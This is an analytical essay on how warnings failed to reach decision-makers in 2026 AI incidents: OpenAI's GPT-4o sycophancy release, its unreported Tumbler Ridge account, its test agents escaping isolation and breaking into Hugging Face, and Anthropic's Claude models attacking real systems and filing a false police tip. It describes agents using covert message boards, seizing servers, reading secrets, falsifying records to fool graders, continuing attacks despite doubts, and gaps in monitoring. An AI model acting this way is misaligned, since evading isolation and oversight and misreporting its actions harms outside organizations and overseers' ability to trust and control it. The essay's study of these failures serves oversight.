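OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance on the chatbot. A post on the company's community forum, also called *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), links to studies of emotional well-being among ChatGPT users by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It says this research hadn't yet become part of its process for releasing models, which doesn't explain why the gap existed.

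OpenAI's longer account contains a better explanation. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone asking for help to hurt others, and didn't cover flattery of well-meaning users. The company also measured hallucination (making things up) and deception, but mainly to track progress. It hadn't paid much attention to people who asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, the users most likely to be hurt by bad encouragement. It also expected the update to be subtle.

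This part of the episode resembles structural secrecy. One group was studying emotional reliance while another released models without testing for it, although OpenAI hasn't said how much the two groups talked. The testers' doubts, however, did reach the people deciding on the release, so structural secrecy doesn't explain that failure. OpenAI gave the doubts too little weight because they were impressions rather than measurements.

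Roger Boisjoly faced a similar difficulty before the Challenger launch, when he couldn't put a number on the risk. But he named the danger and opposed the launch, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its testers did either. OpenAI could also withdraw an update within a day or so. So launching despite the testers' vague objection was a much smaller error than launching Challenger. Still, someone could have asked the testers for examples of what felt off and written a test based on them, and a short delay would have done little harm, since OpenAI considered the update minor.

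OpenAI promised several changes. It said it would:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process, and improve its other automated tests and user trials
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
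- announce even small updates and list their known limitations

The first of these matters most, because a tester would no longer need a number to stop a release. But much depends on how OpenAI applies it, and the company didn't say who could block a launch or how strong a tester's doubts would have to be.

### The account flagged in June 2025

The Tumbler Ridge case began about six weeks after the update. Over several days in June 2025, a 17-year-old in British Columbia described gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT, and an automated system flagged the conversations. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged company leaders to alert Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company.

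BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* explains that a small team at OpenAI reads flagged conversations, and that the company reports a user who poses "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others." After the attack, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described this rule slightly differently. She wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). Planning is harder to find than risk, because a dangerous person may never discuss a plan with a chatbot.

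Accounts differ on who made the decision. The Journal attributed it to unnamed leaders. A lawsuit in British Columbia alleges that 12 monitoring staff saw a serious threat and that the company's leadership refused to notify the police, according to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Thirty later lawsuits allege that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators, according to Bond's (2026) NPR report, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ratified it. The legal phrase means that the plaintiffs believe the claim but can't yet prove it from direct knowledge.

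Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. He told NPR that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that politics or public relations had played any part.

| Account | Who wanted to tell the police | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal, February 2026 | Some of about a dozen staff | OpenAI's leaders |
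| Lawsuit in British Columbia, March 2026 | Twelve monitoring staff | The company's leadership |
| Thirty lawsuits in California, September 2026 | The Intelligence and Investigations team | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
| Kwon for OpenAI, September 2026 | Not stated | Not Lehane; investigators and lawyers report to Kwon |

The difference matters for judging OpenAI's motives. According to Kwon, professionals applied a standard to a difficult case and reached an answer that turned out to be terribly wrong. According to the plaintiffs, executives overrode the professionals' judgment to protect the company's image. In both accounts, someone who could have called the police received the warning and rejected it. Structural secrecy could still have contributed if the people deciding saw only a summary of the conversations.

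### The attack and the days after it

On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher's aide at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. At least 25 other people were hurt.

OpenAI happened to be meeting provincial officials that week about opening an office in British Columbia. Premier David Eby gave a timeline of these contacts, reported in CFJC Today's *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented 'horrific' Tumbler Ridge* (2026):

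| Date | Contact with the province |
|---|---|
| 10 February, about 1:30 p.m. | OpenAI met Rick Glumac, the minister of state for AI, shortly before police announced an active shooter |
| 11 February | OpenAI's representatives met Eby's principal secretary, a couple of hours after police named the attacker |
| 12 February | OpenAI asked the principal secretary how to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) |

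OpenAI didn't tell anyone in government that it might have evidence about the shootings, according to a provincial statement in Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026). Officials did put the company in touch with the police. The public learned of the banned account on 20 February, when the Journal published its report.

OpenAI's silence on 10 February is easy to explain, since nobody had yet named the attacker. The meeting on the 11th looks worse, but it isn't clear that the employees there knew about the account. They were discussing a new office and had no obvious reason to know whom the safety staff had banned eight months earlier. If the safety staff had already linked the account to the attacker that day, the meeting would be a small example of structural secrecy within the larger case.

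OpenAI contacted the police on its own initiative, and there is little sign that it concealed anything from them. Eby, one of its harshest critics, said the company "didn't try to cover it up after the fact", though he also called its earlier silence a "colossal, horrific mistake", as quoted in The Canadian Press' *Eby credits OpenAI for coming clean after mass killings in Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

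Altman agreed to apologize publicly after speaking with Eby and the town's mayor. His letter, dated 23 April, appeared in the local newspaper, Tumbler RidgeLines (2026). He wrote that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI hadn't told the police about the account it banned in June.

### A changed rule and a second account

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February. Two days later O'Leary told him that the company had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible. A case could now qualify even if the user hadn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts were helping to assess difficult cases. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June.

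Her letter says OpenAI had started working with these experts "several months ago", which suggests that the work began before the attack. Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed, but OpenAI didn't answer. The date matters because OpenAI still knew about the June account. If the new rule was in force before 10 February, someone could have applied it to old cases as well as new ones. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked for this kind of review in March. He wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether the RCMP should see it.

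The attacker had also opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users missed. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. The British Columbia lawsuit alleges that she used the account to discuss further violence, including an attack like the one she later carried out. According to Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, the magazine Mother Jones reported in November that ChatGPT had also given her advice about weapon accessories in the months before the shooting.

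OpenAI knew about the June conversations, but the second account complicates the idea that it knew and said nothing. It held the later conversations on its servers, but OpenAI says nobody there had linked them to the banned user. The ban had removed the account that worried its staff without stopping her from using ChatGPT.

### The case for a high threshold

OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. This is a serious argument, because even a good warning system raises many false alarms when the danger is rare.

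Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 500 million users are planning an attack. An automated system flags 45 of them, along with one in 10,000 of the others, or about 50,000 harmless people. Human reviewers then clear 99% of the harmless users and pass 40 of the dangerous ones to the police. The police receive about 540 names, and about 500 of those people were planning nothing. They may have been writing fiction or describing frightening thoughts they would never act on. Some people in distress might stop confiding in a chatbot, or in anyone, if they expected the police to come.

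Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) that a broader duty to report could weaken privacy and expand surveillance by companies. He would rather companies disclose their safety policies and follow uniform standards.

These arguments are strongest against reporting users based on an automated flag alone, and weaker when human reviewers have read the case and several of them consider it dangerous. OpenAI also typically referred only 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, and some employees wanted to refer more while its legal team argued for users' privacy, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, which summarizes another Journal report. The company could have reported somewhat more of the cases that worried its reviewers without coming close to mass surveillance.

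Under the rule, OpenAI also had to judge whether a threat was credible without information that the police had. Local officers had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI's reviewers had only the conversations. Each side's information would have made the other's more alarming, and a report from OpenAI would have brought the two together. Nobody can say what the police would have done with a report eight months before the attack. But a company that waits until its own evidence shows credible and imminent planning will miss cases like this, in which others hold much of the evidence.

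Geist's call for transparency doesn't settle who should set the threshold. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, points out that companies decide for themselves whether to report and face no enforceable consequences when they get it wrong. Eby wants a national standard. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told NPR that nobody examines AI companies' safety systems except the people who profit from them.

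### The lawsuits

In March 2026, the mother of a 12-year-old girl whom the attacker had shot in the head and neck sued OpenAI in British Columbia. In April, families brought seven suits in federal court in San Francisco. According to Michigan Public (2026), they claimed that OpenAI had been negligent and that ChatGPT was a defective product that had failed to challenge the attacker or direct her to real-world help. Students, teachers and others who were at the school filed the 30 suits on 2 September. Eby blamed OpenAI for these suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own suit in California on 21 September.

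By November, OpenAI and Altman were asking a federal judge to dismiss all 41 suits then before the court (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). They argue that they had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist because some people used ChatGPT as one. California requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

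The two sides also disagree about where the case should be heard. OpenAI had argued for British Columbia. The plaintiffs want to keep it in California. They say nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked there, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some families with very little compensation.

In GM's bankruptcy, the owners had to show that the company knew about the switch. OpenAI admits it knew about the June account and decided not to report it, so its motion to dismiss is mainly about whether that knowledge created a duty to act. The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI is trying to keep the attacker's thousands of messages to ChatGPT private. Outsiders can't check whether her June conversations met the company's threshold for reporting without them.

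## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: early signals that did not stop the tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. The warnings came from OpenAI's own tests, which its staff could stop, whereas in the Tumbler Ridge case they had to judge a stranger from a few days of messages. The main account of what OpenAI's staff noticed and decided during the tests is a 37-page technical report that the company published on 26 August.

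### Three warnings before the break-in

One of the evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do) was ExploitGym, which measures how well models attack software. OpenAI ran it without some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full capabilities, and relied on isolation instead. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with each other, but they shared a service called Artifactory, which supplied their software packages. During training runs in May, agents had begun using it to leave each other messages. In the first, an agent asked for a missing file.

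Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using this improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. The technical report doesn't identify the team or say whom it told.

On Saturday 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop, for reasons the report doesn't give. OpenAI later worked out that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before the alert, but the responders seem to have missed this.

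Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents knocked Artifactory out of service. After another alert the next day, responders found that the agents had taken control of it. They shut Artifactory down, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and had a rebuilt version running within hours. OpenAI also told Artifactory's maker about the flaw. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC, according to the report, agents were back on the internet, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

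### What the leaders didn't know

The report's most important admission is that, during the repair of 5 and 6 July, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response." Yet on-call responders had traced an alert to the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it nearly six weeks earlier. The leaders could have learned of the board from the staff who had handled the previous alert, without any information passing from research to security.

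OpenAI is admitting two failures here. Its leaders did not know about the board, which is a case of a stranded warning. The failure to see the board's significance is harder to classify, since someone could have known about it and thought it harmless. Vaughan's definition of structural secrecy covers both failures, but they need different remedies. The leaders might have learned of the board from a searchable log of past alerts, but to see why it mattered, they needed someone who understood how the models had been learning to behave.

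That understanding could have changed the decision to restart. The repair suited a break-in through a software flaw. It wiped the message board only as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report. The people who had seen the board in May could have told the leaders that agents had been trying to reach the internet and each other for weeks. The leaders would then have had reason to expect the agents to look for a new route once OpenAI closed the old one. Fixing Artifactory also didn't change what the model behind most of the break-in had learned, and OpenAI later found that this model had been trained while the first board was in use.

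The admission leaves open whether anyone tried to tell the leaders, and whether the responders of 27 June left notes that the leaders could have read. The wording in the summary is narrower and covers only the leaders responsible for the 5 July response, so other senior people may have known.

### A problem without a category

OpenAI's explanation is that agents can behave in new ways that don't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. According to the technical report, recognizing such behavior can take several teams specializing in alignment (whether models do what their developers intend), safety, security and post-training (the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior).

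The alert of 27 June shows why. To a security responder, it was intruder-like activity during a test in which models had been told to act like intruders. An alignment researcher might have worried more that agents meant to work separately were cooperating. A post-training specialist might have asked whether training had encouraged this behavior. OpenAI later found that it had, since agents had sometimes earned rewards for exploiting their surroundings. Part of the failure was that no single team had all of this information.

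How GM classified the stalls had also determined who dealt with them. At OpenAI, nobody was clearly responsible for a problem that fit no category. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) therefore treats the missed warnings as a failure of governance as well as of monitoring.

But the lack of a category is only a partial excuse. OpenAI's staff didn't need a new concept to see that the isolation had failed, because agents reaching the internet from a test that forbids it is an ordinary security problem, and so is the takeover of a server.

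OpenAI also had automated monitors that might have helped. They read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques during the investigation using what it learned from the incident. In any case, people had already had two weeks' notice from the alert of 27 June.

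### Two companies investigate the same attack

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to a system of autonomous AI agents but said the company didn't know which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI took a week to learn that its own agents were responsible.

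On Sunday 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the next day.

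Each company therefore had evidence that explained the other's. It isn't clear when Hugging Face found the server name, so nobody can say whether a fuller conversation on 17 July would have settled the question three days sooner.

Hugging Face had also failed to act on an alert. According to Anzenna, a security vendor that reviewed Hugging Face's later technical timeline, the company's detection software combined several ambiguous signals into "a coherent attack signal" but didn't raise the alert's priority, so it never reached the staff on call. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* also says the priority wasn't raised, but it says the signals were never combined. Hugging Face's own disclosure supports Anzenna's account that they were. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within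 minutes on any day.

That change addresses Hugging Face's failure but wouldn't have fixed OpenAI's. At Hugging Face, the warning was in the software, but apparently nobody on duty saw it in time. At OpenAI on 27 June, people received the alert, investigated it and correctly identified its cause, then let the test continue.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the incident. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which are records of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that by 13 July, within a week of the restart, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the new board, and about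 700 had joined the attack.

The assessment can't confirm OpenAI's account of its own staff's actions. OpenAI limited the assessment to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the observation in May, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement also excluded any evaluation of how well the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation worked. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). So everything in these reports about who noticed the message board and what the on-call staff advised comes from OpenAI.

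The two accounts mostly agree where they overlap, but they differ on a point that matters for future monitoring. OpenAI says it observed agents trying to falsify their records, but that none of these attempts affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found false outputs in at least 96 of its transcripts, about 7%. All were small trials meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log from the one METR received. If they read the same log, an agent could make a warning harder to find by altering the record.

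Critics doubted that the review was independent. David Krueger, a University of Montreal researcher, said the investigators' access was entirely at OpenAI's discretion (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*), and that investigation could obtain internal messages about the decisions of 27 June and 7 July.

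### How alarming was each signal?

OpenAI published a technical report and a summary on the same day, and they describe the early signals differently. The report says that, with hindsight, some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says they "should have". Only the summary's wording admits fault, since the report's would be true of almost any accident. Choosing between them requires examining each signal as it appeared at the time.

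| Signal | A harmless explanation | What it didn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: messages and internet access | Agents were looking for files missing from their tasks | How they had got past a ban on internet access |
| 27 June: scanning | Models in a hacking test behave like hackers | Why separate agents were communicating and moving through OpenAI's network |
| 5 July: takeover of Artifactory | The software had a flaw, which OpenAI could fix | Whether the agents would try another route |
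| 16 July: Hugging Face's disclosure | Many attackers could be using AI agents | The similarity to what OpenAI had just seen on its own server |

The May signal was a good reason to tell the security team, because a control had failed, even though it gave little indication of what would happen in July. Agents searching for a missing file don't look like a threat to another company, and OpenAI says it has no evidence that their use of Hugging Face in May was connected to the later attack.

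The decision of 27 June is harder to defend. OpenAI had run the tests without its usual safeguards because it assumed the agents were isolated, and the responders had just found that they weren't. That was reason enough to pause, even though the on-call staff can't be blamed for failing to predict the incident, which OpenAI describes as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. Pausing would also have done little harm. A mistaken pause mainly delays a measurement, so it should take much weaker evidence to justify a pause than a report to the police.

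The report doesn't state how many similar alerts the staff were handling. If hacking tests had set off dozens of harmless alarms that month, their advice would be easier to understand. It would also start to look like normalization of deviance, but there is too little evidence about earlier alerts to conclude that.

The evidence was alarming by 5 July, even without hindsight, and the responders acted quickly. The mistake was restarting the tests two days later. The leaders didn't know about the message board, which partly explains the decision, but they already knew about the takeover. Their repairs included limits on what agents could request from Artifactory, which suggests they knew or suspected that agents were responsible. That was reason enough to watch the first new tests closely.

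Another episode may weaken the claim that all this was new to OpenAI. Nolan reported that its agents had also treated a little-used German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. Independent researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that its staff had discovered it. The wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, but OpenAI didn't say when it had learned of them. The restart is harder to excuse if staff knew about the activity before 7 July.

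Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. If the employees are right, structural secrecy doesn't explain the silence. Whether the silence was concealment depends partly on who had a right to be told, and European reporting duties may not cover a model that a company hasn't released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

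### The new rules for stopping a test

OpenAI is adding a misalignment escalation protocol to its existing plan for safety incidents. As the technical report describes it, the protocol will:

- list the behaviors that staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents
- set a response for each level of severity
- name the teams that must take part
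- say who can pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart

OpenAI's monitors now page safety, security and research staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

OpenAI's rule treats uncertainty as a reason to stop, which reverses the burden of proof that NASA's engineers could not meet before both shuttle accidents. On 19 July, the rule could have led to a pause at 12:33, 30 minutes after the alert and about two hours before agents read the stored secrets, if the alert had counted as severe and staff had been able to shut the runs down quickly.

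It is less clear that the rule would have stopped the run on 27 June. The responders knew the activity was real, so they couldn't have dismissed it as a false alarm. But the 30-minute rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and in August OpenAI was still deciding how to grade alerts. The report also describes the rule as part of OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring, while the June alert came from a conventional security tool. Someone could again have judged the activity ordinary for a hacking test.

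The rule would have helped even less in May, when people rather than software noticed the problem. The protocol's only provision for such cases is that reports from employees will be "triaged and escalated appropriately." *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. This process addresses the May failure more directly, if employees use it and the reports reach people who can stop a test.

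After the incident, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run for their most advanced models. A similar requirement for evaluations would have made someone write down, on 7 July, why it was safe to restart.

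OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (late October 2026) describes four layers of automated checks followed by a human response. If each layer passes on only what it rates as serious, a warning could be weakened before it reaches a person, much as the O-ring evidence was in NASA's reviews.

The August report doesn't record any use of the 30-minute rule. To judge the rule, outsiders would need to know how often staff have paused a test and how many of those pauses proved unnecessary. If the rule is working as written, some pauses should prove unnecessary, because staff have to stop before they are sure.

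## Anthropic, 2026: evidence in records that nobody had read

In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, searched its stored test transcripts and found that its models had broken into the computer systems of three organizations. The earliest break-in was in April. No employee had read the relevant transcripts, and by Anthropic's account nobody at Anthropic had noticed anything wrong. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had noticed their agents misbehaving but misjudged it.

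An AI agent creates a record as it works, and that record can contain evidence of something going badly wrong before anyone knows about it. In the industrial cases, each warning began with a person, because somebody had to take apart a booster joint, fly the simulator or examine the wrecked Cobalt before there was anything to report.

### Three months in storage

Anthropic was testing how well Claude could attack software, using exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In each exercise, Claude had to steal a piece of hidden information from a fictional target. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither knew about the open connection until late July. The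 account doesn't explain what each had expected the other to do. Anthropic concedes that a careful check before the tests would have helped reveal the mistake sooner.

On Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It stopped its cyber evaluations the same day and had found all three incidents by Friday. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organizations. The two it managed to reach hadn't detected the break-ins.

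In some of the transcripts, the models came close to stating the problem. In four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the system it was attacking was real but continued the attack. It got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious software would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real, then reasoned that it was still in a simulation and published the software, which ran on fifteen real systems.

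An engineer who wrote a note like that could have shown it to a colleague, as Rodney Rocha did with his unsent email about Columbia. The models worked for between 10 and 34 hours with no human taking part or assigned to receive warnings, so their notes went straight into storage. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found later, the model tried to abort its task and failed. It also had nobody to alert, and it went on to break into outside systems.

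### The search that missed one

Anthropic's first search used AI agents to pick out the relevant transcripts, but they missed a set that also involved internet access. Staff discovered this in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed the break-in on 9 September.

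The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

No staff could have read all these transcripts. At one a minute for 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 4,000 years. But nobody had to read them all, because asking whether any test had reached the internet was enough to find the first three incidents within a day. Anthropic could have asked that in April. It calls the July review proactive, which is fair in that no victim had complained, but OpenAI's disclosure prompted the question.

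Anthropic had automated monitoring but acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that this monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterward. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, puts coverage of internal traffic at between 0.02% and 100%, depending on the category. According to a security writer's commentary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the break-ins all happened where the rate was 0.2%.

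How bad that rate is depends on what Anthropic sampled. If it sampled whole runs at random, it had about a 1.2% chance of picking at least one of the six runs disclosed in July. If it sampled individual responses, it had about a 63% chance of picking at least one from a run of 500. But the monitor might then have seen only one harmless-looking response out of the 500, much as each unit in the earlier pooling example saw only one sign.

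Members of Congress led by Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic on 10 August to find out whether people had missed something too. Casar (2026) called the company's 24 August reply "insufficient". Anthropic hadn't released the logs he asked for, and it hadn't said whether anyone at either company had seen unusual activity before 23 July or who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. Casar saw nothing in the reply to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

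Casar's question about earlier activity matters because the claim that nobody knew rests on Anthropic's word. If an engineer at Irregular had noticed odd traffic in May, this would be an ordinary case of a warning that didn't reach the people who could act on it. Casar also complained that Anthropic hadn't said whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic discovered the missed transcripts in August. If it did so before 24 August, the people drafting the reply either hadn't heard about the discovery or left it out.

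### A changed explanation

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It reasoned that Claude had mistaken real systems for simulated ones because it had been wrongly told that it had no internet access. The transcripts seemed to support this, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation.

By September Anthropic had decided it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the transcript, with the evidence altered. Clearer evidence that the internet was real didn't meaningfully change the model's behavior, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize a real system when they saw each piece of evidence without the preceding context.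 Anthropic now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection.

Reading a transcript is only a first step, because it includes the model's explanation of its own conduct, which can mislead both people and machines. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. These caught the other main incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen did catch it.

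Anthropic now uses this kind of blocking monitor in its own cyber tests. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor stops the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to watch the models' reasoning and network activity during the test.

More monitoring would flag some of the evidence that now goes unread, but reviewers would wrongly dismiss some of those warnings. In a separate effort to find flawed training exercises, Anthropic's human reviewers had dismissed some correct automated flags as false positives, which left the exercises in use longer than they should have been.

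### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July, five days before the review began, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled out the site's form and indicated that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found the submission more than two months later and told the police on 7 October.

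The police then found the tip in the site's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Each organization had held a record of the false tip since July, but no one responsible for acting on it knew about it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the call to Philadelphia, covers this kind of behavior and others, such as working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. Some of the cases involved federal, state and local government websites, and Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. The company says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins.

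The police were more concerned. "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers," they said in a statement, and they called on technology companies to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

Anthropic is probably right that this tip did little damage, but that was because the site's spam filter stopped it. If the tip had reached a detective, the police could have spent weeks on it before Anthropic knew it existed. The timing also shows that the large search didn't rule out smaller incidents, even though Anthropic could say in September that it had found no others as serious as the break-ins.

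### Records with holes in them

The Risk Report describes two cases in which the records themselves were incomplete. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons didn't run on conversations with about 50,000 people hired by outside vendors to give feedback on the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that one setting had turned off both the filters and the log of anything they would have flagged. A reviewer checking the log would have seen no warnings.

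The conversations survived, so Anthropic could review them. A Claude model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that other problems of this kind existed undetected.

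In the second case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started others, and people found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no monitoring record to check.

### Claude reads the company's files

Before publishing the report, Anthropic had a copy of Mythos 5 review the draft section on misalignment. The model had access to internal Slack messages, documents and code, and spent 24 minutes checking whether the section misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew.

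Claude began by pointing out its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the draft candid and largely faithful, with three criticisms:

- one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports"
- a mechanism for keeping certain material out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment, although it could have published a version without the sensitive details

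The review also revealed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the official risk level. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it released the report anyway.

Searches like Claude's are a promising way to overcome knowledge silos. GM's outside lawyers searched its files only after people had died, but a company could run one of these searches before every important decision. The search can cover departments whose staff never talk to each other, and it doesn't depend on anyone deciding that a message is worth sending to their superiors.

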